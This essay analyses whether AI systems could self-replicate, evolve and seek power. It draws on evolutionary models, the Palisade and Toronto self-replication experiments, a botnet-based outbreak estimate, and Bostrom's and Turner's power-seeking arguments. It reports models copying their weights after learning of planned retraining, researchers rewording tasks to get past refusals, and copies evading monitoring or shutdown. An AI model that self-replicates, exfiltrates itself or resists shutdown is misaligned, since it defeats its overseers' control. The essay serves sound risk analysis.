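Suppose that half of 1,000 AI copies hide from monitoring software (*z* = 1) and half do not (*z* = 0). Each evasive copy leaves 1.1 copies on average and each of the others leaves 0.9, so *W* is 1 and the covariance is 0.05. If copying is exact, *D* is zero and the evasive share rises from 50% to 55%. A direct count gives the same result, with 550 evasive copies and 450 others in the next generation. After 50 generations, the evasive share is above 99.99%.

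If engineers correct one in eleven of the new evasive copies, *D* is −0.05, which exactly cancels the effect of selection, and the share stays at 50%. If customers instead prefer systems they can monitor, the two values of *w* change places and the evasive share falls to 45%. The equation is true in all of these cases because it only accounts for whatever change occurs. To reach Hendrycks's conclusion, you also need evidence that evasive systems would leave more copies.

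Selection can also raise a population's average *R* above 1. If 999 copies have an *R* of 0.9 and one has an *R* of 1.1, the total shrinks for about 35 generations, to roughly 53 copies, and then starts to grow, reaching about 122 by the fiftieth generation. Defenders who tracked only the total would see it fall for those 35 generations and could miss that one line was growing. These figures are averages, and the single copy's line would usually die out by chance.

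### Breeders and wild populations

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the main objection to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and many dogs are meek and obedient because people kill dogs that attack them or don't let them breed. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, they argue, AI is domesticated, because companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw.

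Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad one, which includes breeding, to show that AI evolves. But they argue that only blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, tends to produce selfishness. Hendrycks had set this distinction aside in an appendix because it matters little to biological theory. They do agree with him that if AI systems "go feral" and compete to copy themselves without human supervision, selfish ones will probably evolve and would be very dangerous.

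Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies isn't blind either, and that it has sometimes made technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. The two admit that regulators can list the ways a reactor might fail far more easily than the ways a general-purpose AI might. They also stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI.

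Their distinction is a good one, and it means that lions and parasites support Hendrycks's argument much less than they seemed to. But it doesn't undermine his example of the system that is hard to switch off. The company in that example wants a useful product and ends up with one it can't easily remove. Human choice can spread a trait that no human wanted, especially if the trait comes with something they did want.

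*Evolvable AI*, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), took up the dispute in PNAS in April 2026. They too distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. But they doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding cattle. Farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect their control over the herd, whereas developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the biologists' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a replicator needn't be clever to be harmful, citing the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

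Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves. He has a better answer to the complaint that thousands of users, each with their own aims, now modify freely available models. Medieval farmers bred crops in the same decentralised way, and having many different breeders should make it less likely that AI systems all develop the same bad trait. However, there would still be a problem if only one of those systems escaped.

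### What the breeders can see

Breeding works only if the breeders can tell which animals are dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry's answer, in *What Does AI Want?*, is that breeders chose dogs by appearance and behaviour for millennia, knowing nothing about genes.

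Boudry also points out that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, which should make deception a disadvantage, but this applies only to deception the companies notice. He and Friederich concede that an AI that understood the selection process might hide its selfishness, but they call this argument circular because the AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide it.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) suggests that the circle can be broken. In its model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each line gets. If fooling the evaluators earns a system computing power beyond what its real ability earns, evolution selects for both ability and deception. Nothing in the model has intentions. A deceptive variant could arise by accident and spread because it scored well. Boudry and Friederich could still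 reply that developers would have to overlook the trend for many generations, and the model doesn't show how likely that is.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. But an objective test can still measure the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that produce several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When the evaluation has the wrong target, producing more variants leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their scores improve. So Harris's remedy works only if performance on the tasks reflects what people want from the AI.

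Harris also finds that better AI isn't guaranteed. Without further assumptions, the average fitness in his model can fall, even to zero, because a system may design successors worse than itself. But fitness approaches its highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some chance of founding a line of systems just like itself. These theorems describe simplified populations in which AI systems don't communicate or react to people. They show which assumptions matter but don't give a probability of disaster.

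### Copies that never change

Even an AI that escaped and copied itself might not evolve. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a computer can copy a file of numbers exactly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) concludes that a model which spreads by copying its weights replicates but can't evolve, because its copies don't vary. Selection usually lowers mutation rates, since most mutations with any effect are harmful, and a language model could reach a rate of zero, which organisms never can.

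To get variation, Hintze built tiny language models that reproduce less exactly. Each model writes a 1,791-byte text, which is both the program that trains its offspring and the text the offspring learns to repeat. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest had fatal errors, because almost any change breaks a computer program. When Hintze added a long passage of comments, which the computer ignores, a harmless error appeared in one model's comments, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it.

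Language models can evolve in principle, but the method requires training a new model for every generation. Hintze finds that a large model can't yet reproduce by teaching its offspring, for technical and economic reasons.

This is a strong objection to the idea that escaped AI would evolve rapidly and blindly. Exact copying would also help defenders, because their target would stay the same. But the objection does not affect *R*, since exact copies can still spread. Selection also doesn't need mutation if the population is varied from the start, as in the example of the 999 copies and the one. People are already supplying that variation by building and modifying many different models.

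Variation can also come from outside the weights. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that agents can rewrite their own prompts, stored memories and tools as they work. If new copies keep these changes, a line of agents could adapt without any change to its weights.

A capable AI might also redesign its successors on purpose. In Lo and Zhao's model, blind selection can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted individuals are rare at first. Agents that learn and pass on what they learned don't have to wait for those individuals to multiply, and agents that also search among variants of themselves adapt faster still, if they learn well enough. Boudry and Friederich reply that deliberate redesign isn't blind selection, so there's no evolutionary reason to expect selfishness from it. They are right, but that is only partly reassuring, because the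 outcome then depends on the AI's goals, which evolutionary theory can't predict.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Müller and his co-authors also warn that imperfect control makes the problem worse. Just as antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, efforts to delete escaped AI would spare the copies best at hiding. The institute's summary says that human control over AI reproduction must therefore be "absolute and complete".

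That is too strong as a general rule. The risk depends on how many copies an outbreak produces and what fraction of them can evade removal. At an *R* of 0.9, a thousand escaped copies make about 9,000 more before they die out. If one new copy in a million can evade the defenders, the chance that any such copy appears is below 1%. If one in a thousand can, the expected number is about nine. Imperfect control can therefore be enough if the replicator rarely changes, but not if it changes often. Smallpox died out even though vaccinators never reached everyone, but Boudry notes that it is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated.

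Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to stamp out. He expects a long arms race in which well-behaved AI systems help to hunt the feral ones. As a precedent, he cites computer viruses and worms, which have been spreading since the 1980s and have come nowhere near causing civilisation to collapse, even though some alter their own code to avoid detection.

The record of computer worms is the closest precedent anyone has offered, and it covers decades of deliberate attacks. But a worm exploits the security holes its author chose, and defenders can close them. An AI that could find new holes would be harder to keep out. Müller and colleagues note that models in experiments have already hacked into computers and copied themselves. They say this isn't evolution but could lead to it. However, a leading AI model needs far more hardware than a worm, which can run on almost any computer. Hintze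 thinks this would make the AI's spread easy to detect, at least until hardware and algorithms improve.

### Which class AI would join

The replicator argument looks like an inside view, since it begins with how AI might spread. But most of the forecasts people draw from it are about what other replicators have done. Boudry relies on parasites and computer viruses, Müller and colleagues on bacteria and rabies, and TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* on the comparison in its title. They have taken AI out of the class of tools and put it in another class, and there are several to choose from:

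| Class | What usually happened | How AI might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Computer worms | Defenders adapted and the internet survived | It could find new security holes by itself |
| Parasites and pathogens | Many hosts died, but few host species did | It might not always need its hosts |
| Feral dogs | They kept many of the traits people had bred into them | Training may not have produced the traits people intended |
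| Humans reaching new continents | Many large animals died out | Its opponents would have AI of their own |

The row on feral dogs comes from a commenter on Boudry's essay, who pointed out that an escaped AI would be feral rather than wild. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and they still behave more like dogs than wolves. Boudry mentions the large animals as an exception to his rule that one species rarely wipes out another. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) argues that people and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on them as a unit.

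The rule about parasites offers only some reassurance about AI. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, which limits how destructive a surviving parasite can be. An AI needs electricity and computers, and for now it needs people to maintain them, but this limit would disappear if machines could do that work. The record of past extinctions may also understate the danger, since a species that a disease wiped out long ago may have left no trace of the cause.

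These comparisons are analogies by Yudkowsky's test, because a language model seems to differ from a virus and a dog at least as much as they differ from each other. Hendrycks thinks people can still use the theory to predict the broad traits of future AI without knowing how it will work, just as they predicted eclipses before they understood gravity. But the early astronomers were taking an outside view, extrapolating from long records of eclipses, which gave them a far better reference class than anyone has for AI.

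The theory is more useful for working out what to measure. Rana and Singh propose that regulators ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five properties:

- It can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has ways of producing such changes.
- Something, such as a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid removal, favours some versions over others.
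- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how near the danger is, but they all support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry supports it even though he expects humanity to survive an escape, because a replicator can do a great deal of damage without threatening extinction.

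## Experiments in which AI systems copy themselves

Researchers can test whether a system can start new copies of itself, the first property on Rana and Singh's list. In most of these experiments, self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself, including its weights, on another machine. Researchers know far more about whether AI systems can do this when told to than about whether they would do it unasked.

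### From one copy to a chain

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first AI systems to copy themselves successfully. OpenAI and Google had tested their own leading models and reported the lowest level of risk. The Fudan group applied the companies' method to freely available models, including Meta's Llama, and the models made working copies of themselves.

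The test was modest because the group ran few trials and making a copy took only about 30 steps, mostly writing code and typing commands, which language models already did well. The AI also had free access to the place where it put the copy. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute split replication into parts in a set of tests called RepliBench. The seven models it tested were good at obtaining computing power, but struggled to install themselves on it and to keep their access. The Institute warned that a model that passed every part might still fail to replicate itself.

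The whole sequence was the subject of a study at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each AI agent to take over another computer on an isolated network and set up a working model there, and gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. For the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters:

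| Model | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
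| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |

Only the Qwen runs were full self-replication. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT on their own computers, so those models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The samples are small enough that the gap between 19% and 33% could be chance, but the rise from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance.

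Almost all of that rise came from greater success at installing the copy. Opus 4 took control of the target computer in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and left a working copy in 29. The researchers had made the targets easy to take over, so the test provides little evidence about how often the models could take over computers on real networks. But installing a model on a captured machine should be about as hard outside a laboratory as inside one.

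The copies could also copy themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy set up another in Finland, and the Finnish copy set up one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy was working and could have continued.

A single demonstration doesn't give a success rate, but the researchers also tested Qwen3.5-122B at three successive stages, starting each later stage from a copy that had worked. Excluding runs in which the model refused, it succeeded 19%, 9% and 6% of the time. At these rates, if each copy had only one attempt, a chain of copies would complete all three stages about once in a thousand tries.

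In a real outbreak, each copy could make many attempts, so *R* (new copies per copy) would be the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts. At a 33% success rate, *R* passes 1 after three attempts, and at 6% after about 17. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which leaves time for at least 240 attempts. *R* would then be far above 1 if suitable targets were easy to find. But a target needs powerful graphics chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding machines that have them and are also reachable and vulnerable. They didn't test this, because they told each agent where its target was.

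In June 2026, a group at the University of Toronto came closer to a realistic outbreak. Its agent spread through an isolated test network of Windows computers, Linux computers and internet-of-things devices, all with weaknesses common in real companies. The agent ran a freely available model on machines it had taken over, so its computing cost the attacker nothing and no AI company could cut it off.

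This result makes the history of computer worms less reassuring, because the Toronto agent worked out a different plan for each machine. David Lie, a professor at the same university who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American and wanted researchers to develop countermeasures as soon as possible.

The median sceptic in the 2023 study gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. In Palisade's tests, agents have since copied themselves and gained resources, though only by taking over weakly defended computers in a laboratory. Nobody tried to shut the copies down, so on a strict reading the question is still open. But with at least three years left, 1% looks too low.

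### What agents do unasked

All of these agents had been instructed to copy themselves, and many refused. Their refusals were inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first stage, none of 114 at the second and 327 of 421 at the third. Air and colleagues could often get past a refusal by describing the task differently, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

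A refusal shows how a model responds to a person who asks it to spread. To judge the risk that AI escapes by itself, forecasters need to know how often a model tries to copy itself when nobody has asked. Air and colleagues collect several results on this:

- Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to software that manages a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate.
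- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that someone planned to replace them.
- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents which indicated that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its own weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.
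- The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at all, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

These results are compatible because the situations were so different. Cluster software is partly designed to start more copies of a program when demand rises, so some of the attempts Zhang and colleagues counted may have been ordinary administration. Greenblatt and colleagues built a situation in which copying would protect the model's existing values, and the large difference from the 0.5% shows that the situation mattered.

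Anyone who wants a base rate for AI systems copying themselves unasked therefore faces the reference class problem again. The rate is more than half in one class of situations and zero in another, and nobody knows which class looks more like the work that companies will give to AI agents next year. The number of opportunities also matters, because an attempt rate of one in a million would probably never appear in a laboratory but would produce about a thousand attempts in a billion uses.

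Anthropic and OpenAI now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once treated the ability to self-replicate as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category that can't delay a release.

### Three ways for a model to reproduce

Palisade's agents copied weights exactly, and exact copies don't evolve. Hintze therefore tested three ways of reproducing that leave room for variation:

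| Method | What the offspring inherits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | A text that is both a training program and the thing to be learned | Evolved under selection |
| Altered copying | The parent's weights, with small random changes | Died out, stopped changing, or improved slightly and stalled |
| Teaching | The text, and whatever the offspring learns from its parent's output | Copied the text well but lost much of the knowledge |

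For the rebuilding method, Hintze deliberately started with a poor replicator that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. A hundred of these tiny models competed for a fixed amount of computing power. Models that copied themselves accurately produced more working offspring, and models that used less computing power could produce more offspring. Early on, only about a tenth of the population could reproduce. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies, and all 88 working models had inherited the same two mutations, one that widened the network and one that made it learn faster.

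Nobody chose the parents in that experiment, but the outcome depended heavily on the rules Hintze set. In an earlier version, his rules favoured models that reproduced quickly, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its offspring soon took 99 of the 100 places. None of those offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Models that reproduce this way can also learn a skill. One lineage carried a table of moves for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Hintze arranged for most copying errors to occur in the table, and at each step he kept the best-scoring offspring that could reproduce. The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics chip.

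Whatever was not selected for tended to decay. Another line began with 100 facts and could answer questions about all of them, but after 300 steps 26 of the facts had changed and it answered only 84 correctly. This suggests that escaped AI could become dangerous even if Hendrycks is wrong that selection favours selfishness, because good behaviour that didn't help the AI spread might decay. Boudry's commenter expected escaped AI to keep its training, as feral dogs keep much of their breeding. Hintze's result is a reason to doubt this for any AI that copies itself with errors. But the result comes from extremely small models, and an AI that copied its weights exactly would keep its good behaviour.

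The second method, altered copying, takes much less computation because it needs no training, but it worked badly. Random changes to the weights usually broke the program that did the copying, and the average score on the same game rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest of four mutation rates, most populations died out.

Twelve populations survived at that rate because, in each one, a mutation had turned the instruction that alters the weights into an inactive comment, so every later copy was exact. These lines took over because none of their offspring were broken. When Hintze then gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 new populations died out. So selection can favour a replicator that has stopped evolving, which supports the doubts about rapid blind evolution.

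Hintze tried only one of the three methods, teaching, with a real language model. He used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, which Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model can't reproduce its training data, so its offspring has to learn from text the parent generates. Hintze trained the offspring on up to about two billion tokens of this text, which took two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a good gaming graphics card.

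By then most offspring could reproduce the inherited text, many of them perfectly. But on standard tests, they kept only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing, and they lost the most on material unlike what the parent tended to write. More training would help, but Hintze estimates that producing 100 better-trained offspring, each with still only about two thirds of its parent's knowledge, would take four and a half years on one gaming graphics card. He also expects further losses with each generation. If each generation kept a third of its parent's advantage, a great-grandchild would have less than 4% of the original's.

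The models that can be taught cheaply are also not the ones that can write a replicator. Hintze asked 34 models to write a text that would reproduce. Five of the nine leading models succeeded, as did two free ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but none of the 18 he ran on his own machines did. The smallest successful model was 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on the way to Darwinian evolution. He worries more about tiny ones, because selecting them to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks is already feasible. He did not test one method, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy further on a collection of texts that it inherits and changes. Models copied this way could pass on what they had learned without relying on random errors.

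### An estimate from one botnet

The best-known forecast about self-replication also concerns small models. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small AI models might be months away from being able to spread across gadgets such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger free model, GLM-5.2, could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and thought small replicators might be possible soon after.

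Several experiments lie behind this. An article on a Chinese financial news site, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) (The Claude team is at it again), gives the details:

- The researchers bought 15 television boxes for $55 each, connected them and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second.
- A 9-billion-parameter model had to get another small model running on nine kinds of hardware, including a Mac and a gaming card. It managed eight.
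- GLM-5.2 had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight machines on an isolated network. In four of five runs it reached all eight, and in the other it reached seven.

Nobody has yet combined these results into a small model that spreads its own weights from gadget to gadget. Such a model would have to install itself, whereas people set up the model on the television boxes. GLM-5.2 spread a model much smaller than itself, across rented cloud computers rather than gadgets. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the researchers had removed some security measures for the test.

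There is some evidence that such a population could adapt. When each generation passed its notes on solving technical problems to the next, the success rate for installing a model rose from 45% to as much as 84%, according to 华尔街见闻. This didn't require any change to the models' weights. Rana and Singh warned about this kind of inheritance. It avoids the obstacles that stopped Hintze's models, since a note is very easy to copy and a bad one need not break the system that copies it.

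To estimate the size of a possible outbreak, the researchers used Kimwolf, a real botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand television boxes. With 15 boxes running each copy of the model, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies. In BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026), the researchers call this estimate rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet.

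So this warning about an unprecedented kind of AI is largely an outside-view forecast. The predicted size comes from a reference class with one member, Kimwolf, which can't show how much botnets vary. Kimwolf was also very successful, and most attempts to build a botnet probably end up smaller, though an AI that could work out unfamiliar devices might reach some that Kimwolf couldn't. The predicted date comes from extending a trend, a method that no group of forecasters clearly beat in the 2022 tournament. But the trend measures how well small models do on simplified tests, not how fast they would spread among real devices with owners and defenders.

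The outbreak would also be slow. At 0.39 tokens a second, writing 10,000 tokens takes seven hours. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every five days, one group of boxes would take about 12 weeks to reach the size of Kimwolf. It may take longer, because the 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network, while most infected boxes would be in different homes with slower connections between them.

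### The swarm and its doubters

A month earlier, Amodei had warned that between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet. His colleagues' estimate only partly supports this. It suggests that a swarm of small models could be hard to remove, because there would be no central computer to switch off, but not that the swarm would be powerful.

According to 华尔街见闻, a swarm as large as Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone could rent that much power for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. To do what Amodei fears, a swarm would need much better models or much better machines, and those machines would mostly be in monitored data centres.

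Several security experts doubt the threat. One of them, Watkins, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources. This is a good objection to the idea of a leading model spreading across the internet, but it applies less to smaller models, which are improving quickly. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 while running on a single chip that rents for $1 or $2 an hour. The models that could spread most widely are still much weaker than the ones people fear most, but how long that lasts depends on how fast small models improve.

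The size of the models also makes an outbreak easier to notice. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 13 hours to send over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers, busy graphics chips and network scans could all reveal a replicator, but they reply that companies that use AI move large models around all the time. Some of their agents also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first machine, without being prompted to. Such downloads would look more like ordinary traffic, but the site could block them once someone noticed.

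Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thinks the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues largely concede this, since they planted one easy flaw in each target and left out the defences that a real company would have. The Toronto group's network had more typical weaknesses, which partly answers the objection. But none of these experiments ran an agent against defenders who were trying to remove it, which would be necessary to measure *R* properly.

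Watkins expects the nearer danger to come from criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. A small survey of experts for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* asked how the risk would change if the ability to build AI-enabled worms were widely available. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack in 2026 that did $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled, and expected damage from worms rose to tens of billions of dollars a year. That is well below the hundreds of billions that Amodei feared. The survey's findings concern costly crime, for which past worms provide a precedent, and don't depend on an AI wanting to escape.

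## Instrumental convergence and the paperclip maximiser

An AI might try to escape even if nobody gave it that goal. Staying switched on, gaining computing power and keeping spare copies would help with almost any task, so an AI that could plan ahead would have a reason to do these things. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. If it is right, AI systems may try to copy themselves unasked more often as they get better at planning.

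### From a chess robot to human extinction

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

One of Omohundro's examples is a chess-playing robot. It can't win a game while it is unplugged, so if winning is its only goal, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. He takes the reasoning further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). A robot that expected its owner to keep trying would have a reason to kill the owner, and nothing in its goal would count against doing so.

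In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the two ideas behind the paperclip maximiser. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with many different final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, of which Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping the same final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

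The full argument has seven steps. Some are conceptual, so you can check them by reasoning, and others are empirical, so you need evidence about real systems to check them.

1. People build an AI with a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, and the goal extends into the future. (Empirical)
2. The goal gives little or no weight to human survival. (Conceptual as a possibility, empirical as a forecast)
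3. Bostrom's five intermediate goals would each make the AI more likely to achieve its final goal. (Mostly conceptual)
4. The AI notices this and acts on it, and no other goal or trained habit holds it back. (Empirical)
5. People are in the way, because they might switch the AI off and because it could use the resources they live on. (Partly conceptual)
6. The AI is able to overcome people and any other AI that opposes it. (Empirical)
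7. It destroys humanity, on purpose or as a side effect. (Follows from the rest)

Bostrom defends orthogonality by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. An AI with that skill could understand that people don't want to become paperclips and still not care. This is an answer to Franzen, who expects a powerful AI to be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. But orthogonality is only a claim about which AIs are possible, so we can't infer from it which ones companies will build.

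Giving an AI a modest goal might not stop it from acquiring resources. Bostrom points out that an AI told to make just 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, and acquire more resources to check again. Each check would barely increase its certainty, but the AI would continue as long as it had no better use for its time and getting the resources had no downside for it.

He also gives an exception that sceptics could emphasise more. Grabbing resources may not benefit an AI that has rivals of similar power, and he writes that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would change the argument. His case for unlimited expansion is mainly about a single AI that nobody can oppose. Several companies now have AI systems of roughly similar ability, so the exception may be more relevant than his main case in the near future.

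### What the paperclips were for

Bostrom chose paperclips because they are arbitrary. An encyclopaedia-style entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), explains that hardly anyone would give an AI the goal of making paperclips and that this goal has little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Readers can therefore see that the danger doesn't come from malice or a wicked goal.

A participant in the discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* objects that nobody will build a paperclip maximiser. He fears that people who notice this may dismiss the risk from AI along with the example. He is right that the example makes a poor forecast, but Bostrom was using it to refute the general claim that an AI with a harmless goal would be harmless. One imaginable exception is enough to refute that claim, but it can't show how common the exceptions are, which a forecaster needs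 to know.

In 2003, Bostrom also concluded from the same reasoning that an AI which starts out friendly to people will stay friendly if it protects its final goal. He therefore recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal, and thought that building it as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimise the overall risk. So instrumental convergence makes the outcome depend heavily on the first goal, and isn't by itself a reason for pessimism.

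The 2003 paper is also an early statement of the view that AI differs in kind from other inventions, partly because artificial minds would be easy to copy, could make their own plans and need not have human motives. Bostrom concludes that people should be wary of predicting superintelligence from the history of other technologies.

### A theorem about being switched off

Critics such as Pinker have suggested that the fear of power-hungry machines comes from treating machines like people. Bostrom had tried to avoid this. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and he compared the intermediate goals to filing a tax return, which people do for good reasons but not from instinct. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the argument in which the agent has no psychology.

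They worked with Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Its next state depends only on its current state and the action it takes. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in end state A forever, or stay on and then choose end state B, C or D. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the end state matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, for example evenly between 0 and 1, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best for three quarters of reward assignments, and shutting down for one quarter.

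The result holds for any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 5 and 9, even if they aren't drawn at random. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and A gets the 9 in only six. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counting rearrangements in this way.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it with an average over reward functions:

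POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. In the example, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw between 0 and 1. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. By staying on, the agent moves to the state with more power.

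Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, going left means immediate death, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible end states. Staying alive is best for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

Small changes to the four-state example show what the result depends on:

| Change to the example | Share of reward assignments for which staying on is best |
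|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Staying on leads to a choice of 999 end states | 99.9% |
| The agent cares only about the very next state | 50% |
| After staying on, the agent lands in B, C or D at random | 50% |
| Developers always give A the highest reward | 0% |

The agent has to be patient and able to control what happens if it stays on. A weak AI that couldn't steer towards the future it preferred would gain much less from survival. Shutdown also has to be permanent. If someone always switched the agent back on and let it carry on as before, a patient agent would lose nothing by shutting down.

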